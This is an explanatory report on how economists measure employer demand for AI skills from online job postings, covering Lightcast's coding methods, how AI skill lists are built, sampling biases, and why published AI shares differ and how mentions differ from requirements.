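# Employer demand for AI skills in job postings, and how it differs by educational requirement

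## Job postings as evidence of what employers want

Employer demand for AI skills is the extent to which employers look for workers who can build, run or use artificial intelligence systems. Official statistics contain little about it. The main US survey of job openings counts open positions but collects almost nothing on what they require. Economists have therefore turned to online job postings. They search millions of postings for terms on a list of AI skills and calculate the percentage that contain at least one. Some also sort the postings by the education the employer asks for, to learn whether employers want AI skills only in jobs for university graduates or also in jobs open to people with a high school diploma or a two-year associate degree.

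*By Degree(s)* (Galeano, Hodge and Ruder, 2025), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, uses 427.6 million US job postings from 2010 through 2024 as evidence of what employers want. The data came from Lightcast, a labor analytics company formerly named Burning Glass Technologies. Much of the other research on the subject also relies on Lightcast, so the company's methods strongly affect what anyone can conclude.

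### How an advertisement becomes a record

Employers write postings to attract applicants, and a data company has to turn that free text into a row in a table. *Understanding Online Job Ads Data* (Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov, 2014) reproduces a typical advertisement for a senior logistics technician in Linton, Indiana. It lists duties and minimum requirements: computer skills, database knowledge, and either a bachelor's degree, one to two years of related experience, or an equivalent mix of the two. Even with an ordinary advertisement like this one, a coder has to judge what the employer really requires.

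According to its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, Lightcast currently uses programs called spiders to copy advertisements from job boards and company websites, drawn from a list of more than 220,000 current and past sources. Because employers often advertise one job in several places, up to 80 percent of the advertisements the spiders find are duplicates. The spiders skip any advertisement they have already collected from the same site. To find duplicates across sites, Lightcast compares fields such as job title, company and location, and counts all matches within 60 days as one posting.

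Under the 60-day rule, if a company advertised the same job every day for a year on different sites, Lightcast would count six postings. Carnevale and colleagues give the example of an employer that hires five sales representatives from one advertisement, which adds only one posting. A posting is therefore a unit of advertising, and Lightcast itself warns that postings are not the same as vacancies.

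Lightcast codes up to 70 pieces of information per posting. It assigns the occupation using hand-written rules, or a machine learning model where no rule fits. It standardizes the employer's name, usually groups subsidiaries under the parent company, and takes the industry from the employer. Another model tags every education level the text mentions, or marks the posting "Unspecified", which happens often. Lightcast records only advertised pay, which many postings omit. To identify skills, it searches for known terms and their abbreviations and uses context to interpret them. An earlier version of Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* gives the example of "AWS", which can stand for Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. It reports an average of 13 skills per posting.

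It is hard to establish how often the coding is wrong. Carnevale and colleagues report that the Burning Glass software of the time identified a stated education requirement correctly in about 85 percent of cases. Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs*, a critique by researchers who work with such data, criticizes vendors for not publishing their error rates. In a test it describes, four publicly available tools that assign occupations from job titles alone were right only 30 to 49 percent of the time at the most detailed level. Lightcast uses its own method, so those figures do not apply to it directly. Confusing similar occupations also matters little in studies that report only broad groups, such as all computer and mathematical jobs.

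Every four weeks Lightcast recodes its entire archive of job postings with its latest software. When it added the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it searched all its older postings for that skill too. Researchers can therefore compare postings from 2010 and 2024 that were coded the same way. But two teams that obtain the data at different times may get different figures for the same year.

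Lightcast's competitors include the job site Indeed, which publishes research from its own postings through its Hiring Lab. The National Labor Exchange (NLx) is a more open alternative. For *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) processed more than 155 million NLx advertisements with tools they have released for others to inspect and use.

### The AI share

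The standard measure is a simple percentage:

AI share = (AI postings ÷ all postings) × 100

An AI posting is one that mentions at least one skill on the researchers' AI skill list. For a subgroup, such as postings that require a bachelor's degree, the number of AI postings and the total number of postings are both counted within that subgroup.

Galeano and colleagues found nearly 628,000 AI postings in 2024, or 1.7 percent of all postings, up from about 0.5 percent in 2010. These figures imply a total of roughly 37 million postings in 2024, though it could be between about 36 and 38 million because the 1.7 is rounded. A change of 0.1 percentage points in the AI share is therefore about 37,000 postings.

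The number of AI postings can rise partly because total job postings are rising. According to a CBS News report on a Brookings Institution analysis of Lightcast data, AI postings grew by an average of nearly 29 percent a year over 15 years, while postings overall grew by 11 percent. On those figures, the AI share of postings grew by about 16 percent a year (1.29 ÷ 1.11), much more slowly than the number of AI postings.

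The share of job postings that ask for AI skills can rise for two reasons, which Galeano and colleagues separate. Employers may be hiring more people to build AI, or they may want more of their other workers to use it. There is some evidence for both. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs grew from 6.5 percent of US employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, and nearly 27 percent of workers in a 2024 national survey had used generative AI at work.

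Job postings don't label whether an employer wants someone to develop AI or to use it, so researchers rely on occupation to distinguish them. In *Recent Trends in the Demand for AI Skills*, Mohnen and Lee treat computer and mathematical jobs as the ones largely responsible for developing AI and compare them with all other jobs. They found that by 2024, at least 1 percent of postings asked for AI skills in nearly a quarter of all occupations, including technical writers, editors and management analysts. This suggests that use of AI is growing, but the line between developing and using it is increasingly blurry. As Mohnen and Lee point out, programmers now write code with AI tools, so an employer who asks for AI skills in a software posting may want someone to build a model or just someone who works with a coding assistant.

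### What never reaches a posting

Employers fill many jobs without posting them online, as when a restaurant puts a sign in its window or a contractor calls a union hiring hall. Work Shift cites research by Steven Davis and colleagues that found that establishments reporting no vacancies at the end of a month made more than 40 percent of all hires in the following month. Some of them presumably advertised and hired during the following month, so the figure overstates hiring without advertisements, but it suggests that much hiring happens through other channels.

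Employers can also get AI skills by training their current staff. A firm that teaches its accountants to use a chatbot meets its demand for that skill without posting a job. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2016), a study of the Great Recession that used Burning Glass postings, lists such training among the adjustments that postings data cannot capture.

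Some advertised jobs involve AI, but their postings never mention it. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found that 5.5 percent of firms in the Lightcast data had an AI-related posting in 2025, while about 10 percent of businesses in a Census Bureau survey had used AI in the previous two weeks. The comparison is loose because the two sources cover different sets of firms, but the postings figure is lower even though it covers a full year. The AI share of postings is probably best understood as a measure of the AI skills that employers think worth asking applicants for. It is a much weaker measure of how many people work with AI, and it can also overstate that number because some postings never lead to a hire.

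### How well postings match official figures

The usual benchmark in the United States is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly government survey of about 16,000 establishments. JOLTS counts every job open at the end of the month, while Burning Glass counted each posting only in the month it first appeared. To make the two comparable for June 2013, Carnevale and colleagues scaled up 1.6 million new advertisements to an estimated 2.7 million active ones. That is roughly 70 percent of the 3.9 million openings in JOLTS, and they put the normal range at 60 to 70 percent.

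The company's later estimates are higher. Burning Glass put the figure at roughly 85 percent for 2016, and Lightcast now reports an average of 99.1 percent since 2013. That average is hard to reconcile with the two earlier estimates, most likely because the company changed how it collects and counts postings. The ratio can be near 100 percent even if many openings are never advertised online, because jobs counted twice offset the missing ones in the total.

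For measuring demand for AI skills, the occupational mix of postings is a bigger concern than their total number. Hershbein and Kahn compared Burning Glass postings from 2007 and 2010–2015 with official employment data and found that computer and mathematical jobs' share of postings was more than four times their share of employment. Transportation, food service, production and construction jobs were underrepresented. Burning Glass reported a correlation of about 62 percent between the occupational mix of its postings and that of US employment in 2017–2018, compared with 98 percent for the mix of states. The OECD working paper *How well do online job postings match national sources* found that Lightcast data for Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States match official vacancies considerably better by region than by occupation or sector.

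The bias extends beyond one company, though its size varies. LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* summarizes a comparison of 11.5 million NLx postings with workers' actual job changes in 2025. Computer and mathematical jobs made up 7 percent of postings but 4 percent of job changes, apparently because employers advertise a single remote job in many states at once. This excess matters because computer and mathematical postings are the most likely to ask for AI skills. In the Atlanta Fed's data, 12.3 percent of them did in 2024, compared with 3.2 percent or less in every other broad group. If Lightcast's postings had the same three-point excess, that alone would add about a third of a percentage point to an overall AI share of 1.7 percent.

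Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) tests Indeed's postings against public employment statistics in eight countries, using data from 2018 to 2022. The postings overrepresented construction in all eight, the reverse of the pattern in the Burning Glass and NLx data, and tended to underrepresent healthcare and finance. By occupation, they matched new hires well in the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany and the Netherlands, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.86, and less well in Italy (0.65) and Spain (0.53). For the United Kingdom, Lightcast reports a correlation of 0.87 between its active postings and the Office for National Statistics' vacancy figures over ten years, but this covers only the total number of vacancies, not the kinds of jobs.

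Researchers can correct for some of the mismatch between postings and employment. Cammeraat and Squicciarini (2021), in *Burning Glass Technologies' data use in policy-relevant analysis*, propose weights that make the occupational mix of postings match official employment figures. The Atlanta Fed's percentages, however, are unweighted shares of postings.

There is less direct evidence on education, and it is older. Carnevale and colleagues estimated that employers posted online 80 to 90 percent of openings for people with at least a bachelor's degree, 40 to 60 percent of openings for high school graduates, and 30 to 40 percent of openings for people with some college or an associate degree. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. JOLTS does not break down openings by education, so they used the education of the existing workforce as a stand-in, and they had to impute the requirement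 for the half of advertisements that gave none. They also expected the gap to narrow as more employers moved online. Hershbein and Kahn found that occupations and cities where more workers had bachelor's degrees also had more postings that asked for a college degree. This gives some reassurance that stated requirements are meaningful, but it does not show how many openings are missing at each education level.

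Uneven coverage distorts the overall AI share more than it distorts the share within a degree level. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of openings for graduates and non-graduates, and employers ask for AI skills in 5 percent of the graduate openings and 0.5 percent of the others. The true overall share is 2.75 percent. If employers advertise 85 percent of the graduate openings online but only half of the others, the measured share rises to 3.3 percent. The share within each group stays correct as long as the jobs advertised online resemble the rest. That is a large assumption for associate-degree jobs, since most of those openings may not have been advertised online.

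### When the pool changes: the 2023 dip

A constant bias in online postings would not distort trends. According to Hershbein and Kahn, the bias was fairly constant between 2007 and 2015, and computing jobs became slightly less overrepresented. That change would, if anything, have lowered the AI share. Liu and Webber are more cautious about longer periods, because the kinds of jobs that employers post online have probably changed. The way postings are collected has also changed. Burning Glass searched about 15,000 sites in 2014, a small fraction of Lightcast's current list, although Carnevale and colleagues found that 501 sources supplied 91 percent of the advertisements.

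Employers can also change the overall AI share by posting a different mix of jobs. The overall share is an average of the shares in each occupation, weighted by how many postings each occupation has. Suppose a company posts 1,000 software jobs, a fifth of which ask for AI skills, and 1,000 warehouse jobs, none of which do. Its AI share is 10 percent. If it posts 500 software jobs and 1,500 warehouse jobs the next year, with the same requirements, its AI share falls to 5 percent.

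The share of job postings asking for AI skills fell in 2023, amid the excitement over ChatGPT. Galeano and colleagues show a drop from 1.6 percent in 2022 to 1.3 percent in 2023, followed by a rebound to 1.7 percent in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which also uses Lightcast data but a different list of AI skills, shows a drop from 2.0 to 1.6 percent. In the Stanford report, Lightcast attributes the drop to large AI employers such as Amazon, Deloitte and Capital One cutting back their postings, and to many companies shifting toward other kinds of work. Amazon, for example, advertised relatively more jobs for delivery drivers and packagers, and relatively fewer for software developers and data scientists.

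Lightcast has not published a calculation of how much of the fall this accounts for. The Stanford report says the company "speculates", and Hatton, writing for Lightcast in *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?*, calls it "one potential explanation". It is plausible because AI postings come from few employers. Indeed Hiring Lab found that roughly 95 percent of hiring firms had never posted an AI job by late 2025, and that among firms that had adopted AI, an average of more than 40 percent of postings mentioned it.

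Indeed's own data partly support the explanation. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) recorded a fall in the AI share of postings from 3.3 percent in March 2022 to 1.64 percent in June 2023. The mix of jobs changed over roughly the same period, as software development postings fell sharply. By the end of February 2024 they were 67 percent below their March 2022 level. But the AI share within software development also fell between early 2022 and the summer of 2023, which a shift toward drivers and packagers cannot explain. It seems that either some employers asked for AI skills less often or the software jobs that disappeared were disproportionately AI jobs.

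From June 2023 to February 2024, software postings fell by another 11 percent, but AI jobs' share of all postings recovered to 2 percent, mainly because AI jobs grew from 19 to 22 percent of software postings. The share has kept rising since then, and Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* puts the US figure at about 2.5 percent for 2025, up 55 percent in a year.

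## Choosing which words count as an AI skill

Lightcast puts the AI share of job postings at about 2.5 percent for 2025. The Atlanta Fed's *The Geography of AI Demand in the Southeast* (2026), which also uses Lightcast's postings, puts the national share at about 3 percent as of December 2025, and Indeed Hiring Lab puts it at 4.2 percent at the end of that month. All three count a posting as an AI posting if it contains a single AI term, so the result depends heavily on which terms the researchers look for. It also depends on whose postings they search and over what period, and these differences are easy to mistake for real changes in demand.

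### Ways to build an AI skill list

The easiest method is to borrow a category from a skills taxonomy, a catalogue that gives each skill a standard name and groups it with similar ones. Lightcast's public taxonomy has more than 32,000 entries, covering the ability to do particular tasks as well as knowledge of subjects and tools. Mohnen and Lee used its category "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as their list of AI skills. Other teams can easily repeat such a study, but they have to accept Lightcast's view of what belongs in the category.

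Galeano and colleagues started from the same category and added the taxonomy's category for natural language processing (software that analyzes or produces human language), which brought the list to 294 skills. They then read through categories related to science and engineering, searched the whole taxonomy for words such as "machine learning" and "generative", and checked whether each candidate was really an AI skill. This added 55 skills, for a total of 349.

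One of the 55 is Apache Spark, an engine for processing large datasets that developers often use in machine learning. Companies also use Spark for ordinary data work, so a posting for someone to combine sales records can be counted as an AI posting. Leaving Spark out, however, can exclude machine learning jobs, because some employers describe them only by naming the tools.

The wider list seems to have changed the overall result very little. Mohnen and Lee's single category gave an AI share of 1.62 percent for January to August 2024, and Galeano and colleagues found 1.7 percent for the full year. That gap may partly reflect growth in the last four months. The wider list probably added few postings because many that mention one of the added skills also mention machine learning or AI, so they were already counted.

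Researchers who have the full text of postings can search it for keywords instead. Indeed Hiring Lab searched postings from July 2024 to June 2025 for 591 keywords, including "deep learning", "agentic AI" and "vibe coding" (having an AI system write software from instructions in everyday language). Researchers can add slang like this to a keyword list as soon as employers start using it. The 591 keywords aren't comparable to the Atlanta Fed's 349 skills, because Lightcast groups different spellings and abbreviations under one skill, while a keyword list may need a separate entry for each.

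For its regular AI Tracker, Indeed Hiring Lab also counts "data science" as an AI keyword. Many data scientists build machine learning models, but others mainly produce statistics and charts. This choice probably helps explain why the lab found AI terms in 45 percent of data and analytics postings at the end of 2025, compared with 15 percent in marketing and 9 percent in human resources.

Instead of matching postings against a list of terms, researchers can have a language model read each posting in full and classify whether the job calls for AI skills. This could identify AI jobs from a description of the duties, even if the employer used none of the usual terms, and disregard terms unrelated to the work. But the results depend on the model and the wording of the prompt, so a team that switches models may have to reclassify its entire archive to keep the trend comparable.

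Indeed Hiring Lab relied less on language technology. It first found AI postings by keyword, then extracted the words around each keyword, grouped these passages by theme with topic-modeling software, and had a small language model describe the themes. This helps show what employers mean by AI, but it can't find postings that the keywords missed.

### Why a longer list may find fewer postings

AI skill lists vary widely in length. Bone and co-authors used 157 skills in their study of UK postings, fewer than half of the 349 that Galeano and colleagues used at the Atlanta Fed. Lightcast now tracks more than 300 for Stanford's AI Index (*The Stanford AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). But the length of a list is a poor guide to the AI share it produces. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the AI share of US postings at 1.8 percent for 2024, slightly more than Galeano and colleagues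 found.

A few common terms account for most AI postings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts AI postings at 2.56 percent of all US postings in 2025 and breaks that figure down into ten groups of skills. The broad group "artificial intelligence" appears in 1.70 percent of all postings, or two-thirds of the AI postings, and machine learning appears in 0.99 percent. Indeed Hiring Lab found the term "AI" in nearly 74 percent of the AI postings in its sample, but ChatGPT in only 2 percent. Removing a hundred rare techniques from a list would probably change the overall AI share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

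The remaining groups are much smaller. Natural language processing appears in 0.22 percent of all postings, neural networks in 0.20, autonomous driving in 0.14, image recognition in 0.09, robotics in 0.08, and AI ethics and governance in 0.05. The rest are two newer groups, generative AI and AI agents. The ten percentages add up to 4.11, more than the overall AI share of 2.56 percent, because one posting can fall into several groups. The average AI posting falls into about 1.6. Removing robotics and autonomous driving from the list would lower the AI share by at most 0.22 percentage points, and by less if some of those postings also ask for machine learning.

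Lightcast doesn't count Python as an AI skill in itself, and this is its most consequential omission, because people write much of today's AI software in Python. Stanford HAI reports that employers asked for Python in 258,674 AI postings in 2025. California's 170,881 AI postings were 17.18 percent of the national total, which implies about 995,000 nationwide, so roughly a quarter of AI postings listed Python. But if Lightcast counted it, ordinary web development jobs would become AI postings, and the AI share would rise for reasons that have little to do with AI. Spark raises the same problem on a smaller scale, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether to count it.

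Word lists can also miss product names, because these change so fast. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reports that in September 2026, mentions of Anthropic's Claude in job advertisements on the Australian site SEEK were up 274 percent in a quarter, and mentions of Google's Gemini were up 156 percent. A list from early 2025 might contain neither name. This would have little effect on the overall AI share as long as employers who name Claude also write "AI" in the same advertisement, but a study of which tools employers want would be badly out of date.

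### Generative-AI and agentic-AI skills

Generative-AI skills are worth counting separately because they appeared in almost no postings before 2023 and their mentions have grown quickly since. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes the rise in AI mentions between mid-2020 and early 2022 to older techniques such as machine learning, and the recovery that began in mid-2023 to generative-AI skills.

In Lightcast's US data, skills in the generative-AI group appeared in 0.05 percent of postings in 2023 and 0.22 percent in 2024, according to Lightcast. Stanford HAI gives 0.41 percent for 2025. Growth has slowed in percentage terms, but the group gained slightly more points in 2025 (0.19) than in 2024 (0.17). The number of US postings for some individual skills, with 2023 figures from Lightcast and the later ones from Stanford HAI, was:

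| Skill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative artificial intelligence | 16,000 | 65,557 | 138,188 |
| Large language modeling | 5,000 | 19,045 | 38,526 |
| Prompt engineering | 1,400 | 6,152 | 22,227 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | – | 2,885 | 12,609 |
| ChatGPT | – | 5,535 | 14,376 |
| AI agents | – | 1,310 | 15,217 |
| Agentic AI | – | 151 | 16,541 |

Prompt engineering is the skill of writing effective instructions for a model, and retrieval-augmented generation means having a model look up documents before it answers. Use of both terms grew faster in 2025 than use of the general phrase "generative artificial intelligence".

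On these figures, the generative-AI group appears in only about 16 percent of AI postings (0.41 ÷ 2.56), which surely underestimates how many employers have generative AI in mind. An employer who asks an office manager for "experience with AI tools" very likely means a chatbot, but the posting falls into the broad "artificial intelligence" group. Such vague wording makes it harder to separate demand for generative AI from demand for AI in general.

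Stanford HAI states that generative-AI mentions grew by 111 percent from 2024 to 2025 while their share of AI postings fell by 5 percent. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the number of AI postings did not double. The chart behind the second statement shows the phrase "generative artificial intelligence" at 63 percent. The phrase appeared in 138,188 postings, so the percentage is based on a total of about 221,000, which is roughly the number of mentions of all generative-AI skills together. The phrase appeared in about 14 percent of the roughly 995,000 AI postings, and that proportion rose in 2025. Its share of generative-AI skill mentions fell as more employers named specific skills.

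The 2026 edition of the AI Index was the first to include a group of skills for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Lightcast added the group in an update that put 24 new skills on the list. Skills in the group appeared in 0.23 percent of US postings in 2025. The group's growth rates are very high because it started from a very small base. Postings that mention "agentic AI" rose by more than 10,000 percent but still made up only about 0.04 percent of all postings.

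Postings that mention ChatGPT, chatbots and conversational AI also increased, by 160 percent in the case of ChatGPT. Lightcast nevertheless reports a decrease for all three, which it takes as evidence that uses of AI have moved beyond the chat window. They decreased only relative to the agentic skills that Lightcast placed in the same group, where ChatGPT fell from 25 percent of mentions to 16 percent. Employers seem to have added agents to what they ask for without losing interest in chatbots. The SEEK figures for Australia fit this pattern, since Dynamic Business reports that mentions of agentic AI nearly tripled in the year to September 2026 while mentions of generative AI grew by 31 percent.

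### What happens to the trend when the list changes

Lightcast revises its AI skill list every year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). Freezing the list would be worse, because it would understate growth by more each year as employers adopted new words. A list frozen in 2021, for example, would contain neither prompt engineering nor agentic AI.

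Lightcast searches its old postings for new skills too, so each edition applies the same list to every year. But the list fits recent postings better, because the people who update it know today's vocabulary best and add terms when employers start to use them. If they also drop terms that have gone out of fashion, an employer who asked for AI skills in 2012, in the language of the time, is less likely to be counted than one who asks for them now. This would make the long-run rise look somewhat steeper than it was.

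The new agentic-AI group added at most 0.23 percentage points to the US figure of 2.56 percent for 2025. It probably added much less, because many of those postings presumably also contain a term such as "artificial intelligence".

Revisions to past years may matter more. Lightcast reported that the US figure rose by 55 percent in 2025. If this refers to the AI share, it implies a share of about 1.65 percent for 2024, but the previous edition of the AI Index put it at 1.8 percent. Counts for single skills also fell slightly. For example, Lightcast originally reported more than 66,000 postings for generative AI in 2024, but the newer edition has 65,557. Adding skills to a list can't reduce the number of AI postings, so other changes must be responsible, such as better removal of duplicates or stricter coding. Stanford HAI says that data updates may make its historical counts differ from earlier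 editions, but that year-over-year trends are still consistent. Comparing the old figure for 2024 (1.8 percent) with the new one for 2025 (2.56 percent) gives growth of 42 percent instead of 55, so it is safer to take a whole series from a single edition.

### One AI skill or several

With all these lists, one matching term is enough for a posting to count as an AI posting. A posting for a machine learning engineer that names a dozen techniques therefore counts the same as one for a copywriter that mentions ChatGPT once.

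A low threshold makes the AI share sensitive to small errors. Suppose that 1.7 percent of postings really ask for AI skills and an ambiguous term on the list wrongly flags 3 in every 1,000 of the others. The measured share is then 2.0 percent, about a sixth too high. Where the true share is only 0.5 percent, the same error raises the measured share to 0.8 percent, which is 60 percent too high. False matches therefore inflate the share most for jobs in which employers rarely ask for AI skills, including many that don't require a degree. Requiring two AI skills would remove most of these errors, but it would also exclude the copywriter, whose job is a good example of AI spreading beyond software.

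The Atlanta Fed avoids choosing between the two by counting how many different AI skills each posting contains. Its 2026 study, which covers six southeastern states from 2010 to 2025, sorts AI postings into those with one to four AI skills, five to nine, and ten or more. Lightcast has reported an average of 13 skills of any kind per posting, so a posting with ten AI skills is likely to be for a specialist. Most AI postings in the Southeast fall into the lowest group and tend to list the same few skills: artificial intelligence, machine learning, predictive analytics, robots and generative AI. Only a small proportion have ten or more.

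A threshold of five would cut the Southeast's AI share by more than half. The study concludes that employers often add AI skills to broader roles instead of hiring specialists. That is plausible, but the lowest group combines postings that mention AI once with postings that list four AI skills, which may well be for specialists too. The count also depends on the list of skills used. The same posting will have a higher count under a list with separate entries for deep learning, neural networks and decision trees than under one that has only machine learning, so the boundaries at five and ten are meaningful only for a particular list.

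To compare places, the Atlanta Fed divides the local AI share by the national one, a ratio called a location quotient. A value above 1 means that employers there ask for AI skills more often than the national average. Georgia has the highest AI share of the six states, 2.93 percent against about 3 percent nationally, a ratio of 0.98. Using Lightcast's list for the AI Index, Stanford HAI found 2.44 percent for Georgia and 2.56 percent for the country in 2025, a ratio of 0.95. The two estimates of Georgia's AI share differ by about half a percentage point, but the ratios are nearly the same.

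Using a longer list of AI skills has little effect on comparisons between places because it raises the local and national figures by similar proportions. It can distort comparisons between kinds of jobs more. For example, adding Apache Spark considerably raises the share of data engineering postings counted as requiring AI skills but hardly changes the share for nursing.

Within states, AI postings are concentrated in large metropolitan areas. Atlanta accounts for more than four-fifths of Georgia's, while Florida's are spread over several cities. The study's county map probably exaggerates this concentration because it leaves out counties with fewer than 500 AI postings. At an AI share of 3 percent, a county would need nearly 17,000 total postings to be included, so most rural areas are excluded regardless of what their employers ask for. The Atlanta Fed also measured how much each area's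 AI postings depend on a few employers by adding up the squares of each employer's share. Most areas, including Atlanta, scored low, but some smaller ones, such as Gainesville, Florida, scored higher. In those areas, the AI share could change noticeably if one large employer reworded its postings.

### Reconciling the published shares

The Atlanta Fed's two national figures, 1.7 percent for 2024 and about 3 percent as of December 2025, come from lists built the same way, so most of the difference is probably growth. "As of December 2025" could mean that month alone or the year ending that month. If it means the month alone, the figure should be higher than Stanford HAI's 2.56 percent for all of 2025, because the AI share was rising.

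Indeed's figure for the end of 2025, a seven-day average of 4.2 percent, is more than a percentage point higher than the Atlanta Fed's. Indeed searches only the postings on its own site, counts "data science" as AI, and includes keywords that describe the company rather than the job. Measuring how much each of these contributes to the gap would require running both keyword lists on the same postings. Indeed's share has risen quickly since then. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026) gives 4.9 percent for the end of February 2026, and Indeed Hiring Lab reports 5.4 percent for the end of April and 5.9 percent for June.

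Part of the earlier rise in the AI share of Indeed postings came from weak hiring overall. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, AI postings at the end of 2025 were 134 percent above their February 2020 level but still below their early 2022 peak. Their share reached a record because total postings had fallen to only 6 percent above the February 2020 level.

Handshake is a US job site for college students and recent graduates. Collab365's *Entry-level job ads double mentions of AI skills year on year* summarizes its data for March 2026, when 4.2 percent of full-time early-career jobs and 10.3 percent of internships mentioned AI keywords, about twice as many as a year before. The 4.2 percent happens to match Indeed's figure for December 2025, but Indeed's was around 5 percent by March. Handshake's share was lower even though its employers recruit college students. Its keywords may be narrower, and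 employers may seek AI specialists mainly among experienced workers.

The highest figure by far comes from a survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE). *Demand for AI Skills in Entry-level Jobs Nearly Triples Since Fall 2025* reports that, according to the employers surveyed, more than a third of entry-level jobs require AI skills. NACE surveyed 185 employers in February and March 2026, including 142 of its members, about a fifth of those eligible. Employers interested in AI may have been more willing to respond, and each could decide what counted as an AI skill.

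Employers in the same survey gave much lower figures for job descriptions. NACE's *Ready or Reluctant* reports that AI skills appeared in 16.5 percent of job descriptions in the spring, up from 10.5 percent in the fall. NACE's *Job Outlook 2026* (2025) put the share of jobs requiring AI skills at 13.3 percent in the fall. By employers' own account, that share nearly tripled within about six months, while the share of job descriptions mentioning AI skills rose by little more than half. If the answers are accurate, fewer than half of the entry-level jobs that require AI skills mention them in the job description, so no list of AI skill terms would find the rest.

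| Source | Date | What counts as AI | Pool | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galeano and colleagues | 2024, full year | 349 skills, at least one | US postings collected by Lightcast | Postings | 1.7% |
| Stanford HAI | 2025, full year | Over 300 skills, at least one | US postings collected by Lightcast | Postings | 2.56% |
| Atlanta Fed | As of December 2025 | Two Lightcast categories plus additions, at least one skill | US postings collected by Lightcast | Postings | About 3% |
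| Indeed Hiring Lab | End of December 2025 | Keywords, including "data science" | US postings on Indeed | Postings, seven-day average | 4.2% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | June 2026 | Keywords, including "data science" | US postings on Indeed | Postings, seven-day average | 5.9% |
| Handshake, in Collab365 | March 2026 | AI keywords | Full-time early-career jobs on Handshake | Postings | 4.2% |
| Handshake, in Collab365 | March 2026 | AI keywords | Internships on Handshake | Postings | 10.3% |
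| NACE | February–March 2026 | Employer's own judgment | Entry-level jobs at surveyed employers | Job descriptions | 16.5% |
| NACE | February–March 2026 | Employer's own judgment | Entry-level jobs at surveyed employers | Jobs | Over one-third |

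## Telling a requirement from a mention

Some employers want AI skills but leave them out of the job description, while others mention AI without requiring applicants to know anything about it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, reproduce a posting for a customer service representative at HireQuotient, a recruitment software company. The posting uses the term "generative AI" to describe the company's product, but the job is to handle complaints and give support by chat, email and phone. A keyword search would still count it as an AI posting.

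News coverage often misses the distinction between mentioning AI and requiring it. *AI Is Becoming a Default Job Requirement, Indeed Report Finds* (Ticong, 2026) relies on Indeed's figure of 4.2 percent, which is the share of postings that mention AI. Even if every mention were a requirement, nearly 96 percent of postings would have no AI requirement.

Disclosure laws can also increase the number of postings that mention AI. Wilson (2026) reports in *Ontario* that the share of the Canadian province's job postings mentioning AI tripled. Since January 2026, the province's Working for Workers Four Act has required many employers to disclose in their postings whether they use AI to screen applicants. Part of the increase may therefore come from these legal notices, which are as likely to appear in a posting for a warehouse worker as in one for a data scientist.

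### What Indeed found around the keywords

Indeed Hiring Lab examined how employers use AI terms in a sample of several hundred thousand postings from July 2024 to June 2025. It grouped the text around the keywords into 27 themes, then merged these into five categories. It assigned each posting to the one category that fitted best statistically, or to none if no theme was clear.

| Category | Share of AI postings | Typical content |
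|---|---|---|
| Core AI development and use | 52.1% | Building models, adding AI to products, writing prompts |
| AI recruiting tools | 13.6% | Software that handles applications or texts candidates |
| Transportation load matching | 1% | Software that matches truck drivers with shipments |
| Systems design; AI-powered services and tools | About 8% together | Networks and data storage; customer chatbots |
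| No clear theme | About 25% | Slogans and vague references to AI |

The 52 percent is the closest of these figures to a count of postings in which employers ask for AI skills, but it is only an approximation. The core category includes themes such as cloud services and business solutions, where some employers may be describing what they sell. The unclear quarter also includes some real requirements. Indeed Hiring Lab's examples of vague mentions include both "we are an AI-first company" and "familiarity with AI", but the latter is something an employer wants from the applicant.

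Putting each posting in only one category also hides overlaps. If a hospital wants an analyst who knows machine learning and also tells applicants that AI will help process their applications, its posting is counted in just one category. In describing its method, the lab doesn't mention checking its results against postings labeled by people, so the error rate is unknown.

These percentages show roughly how much the definition matters. If they also applied to Indeed's AI share, which was 4.2 percent at the end of 2025, leaving out postings about recruiting tools would lower it to 3.6 percent, and counting only the core category would lower it to 2.2 percent.

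### From occupations to degree levels

The mix of categories varies widely by occupation. In food preparation and service, 95 percent of AI mentions concern tools for recruiting workers, as when a restaurant directs applicants to an automated hiring platform. In driving, 47 percent of postings that mention AI refer to load matching. In arts and entertainment, marketing and management, more than 60 percent of AI postings fall into the core category, even though few of these jobs involve developing AI.

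About 70 percent of AI postings for nurses and medical technicians also fall into the recruiting tools category. That figure is probably too high, because when the lab merged themes, it put some passages about patient care and healthcare innovation into that category.

Indeed doesn't break down its findings by education, so applying them to degree levels is an inference. That inference is reasonable for postings that require only a high school diploma, since food preparation jobs seldom ask for more. But nursing postings often require an associate or bachelor's degree, so incidental mentions probably inflate the AI share at those levels too.

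The Atlanta Fed's figures by degree level may include fewer recruitment notices because Lightcast's software uses context. The software can still pick up more than formal requirements. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), which uses Lightcast's generative-AI labels, interprets them as indicating either skills required of new workers or descriptions of work that involves the tools.

### How errors distort a comparison

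To find out how often software mistakes a mention for a requirement, researchers can have people read a sample of postings and compare their judgments with the software's. Three measures describe the result:

- **Precision** is the percentage of flagged postings that really ask for AI skills.
- **Recall** is the percentage of postings that really ask for AI skills that the software flags.
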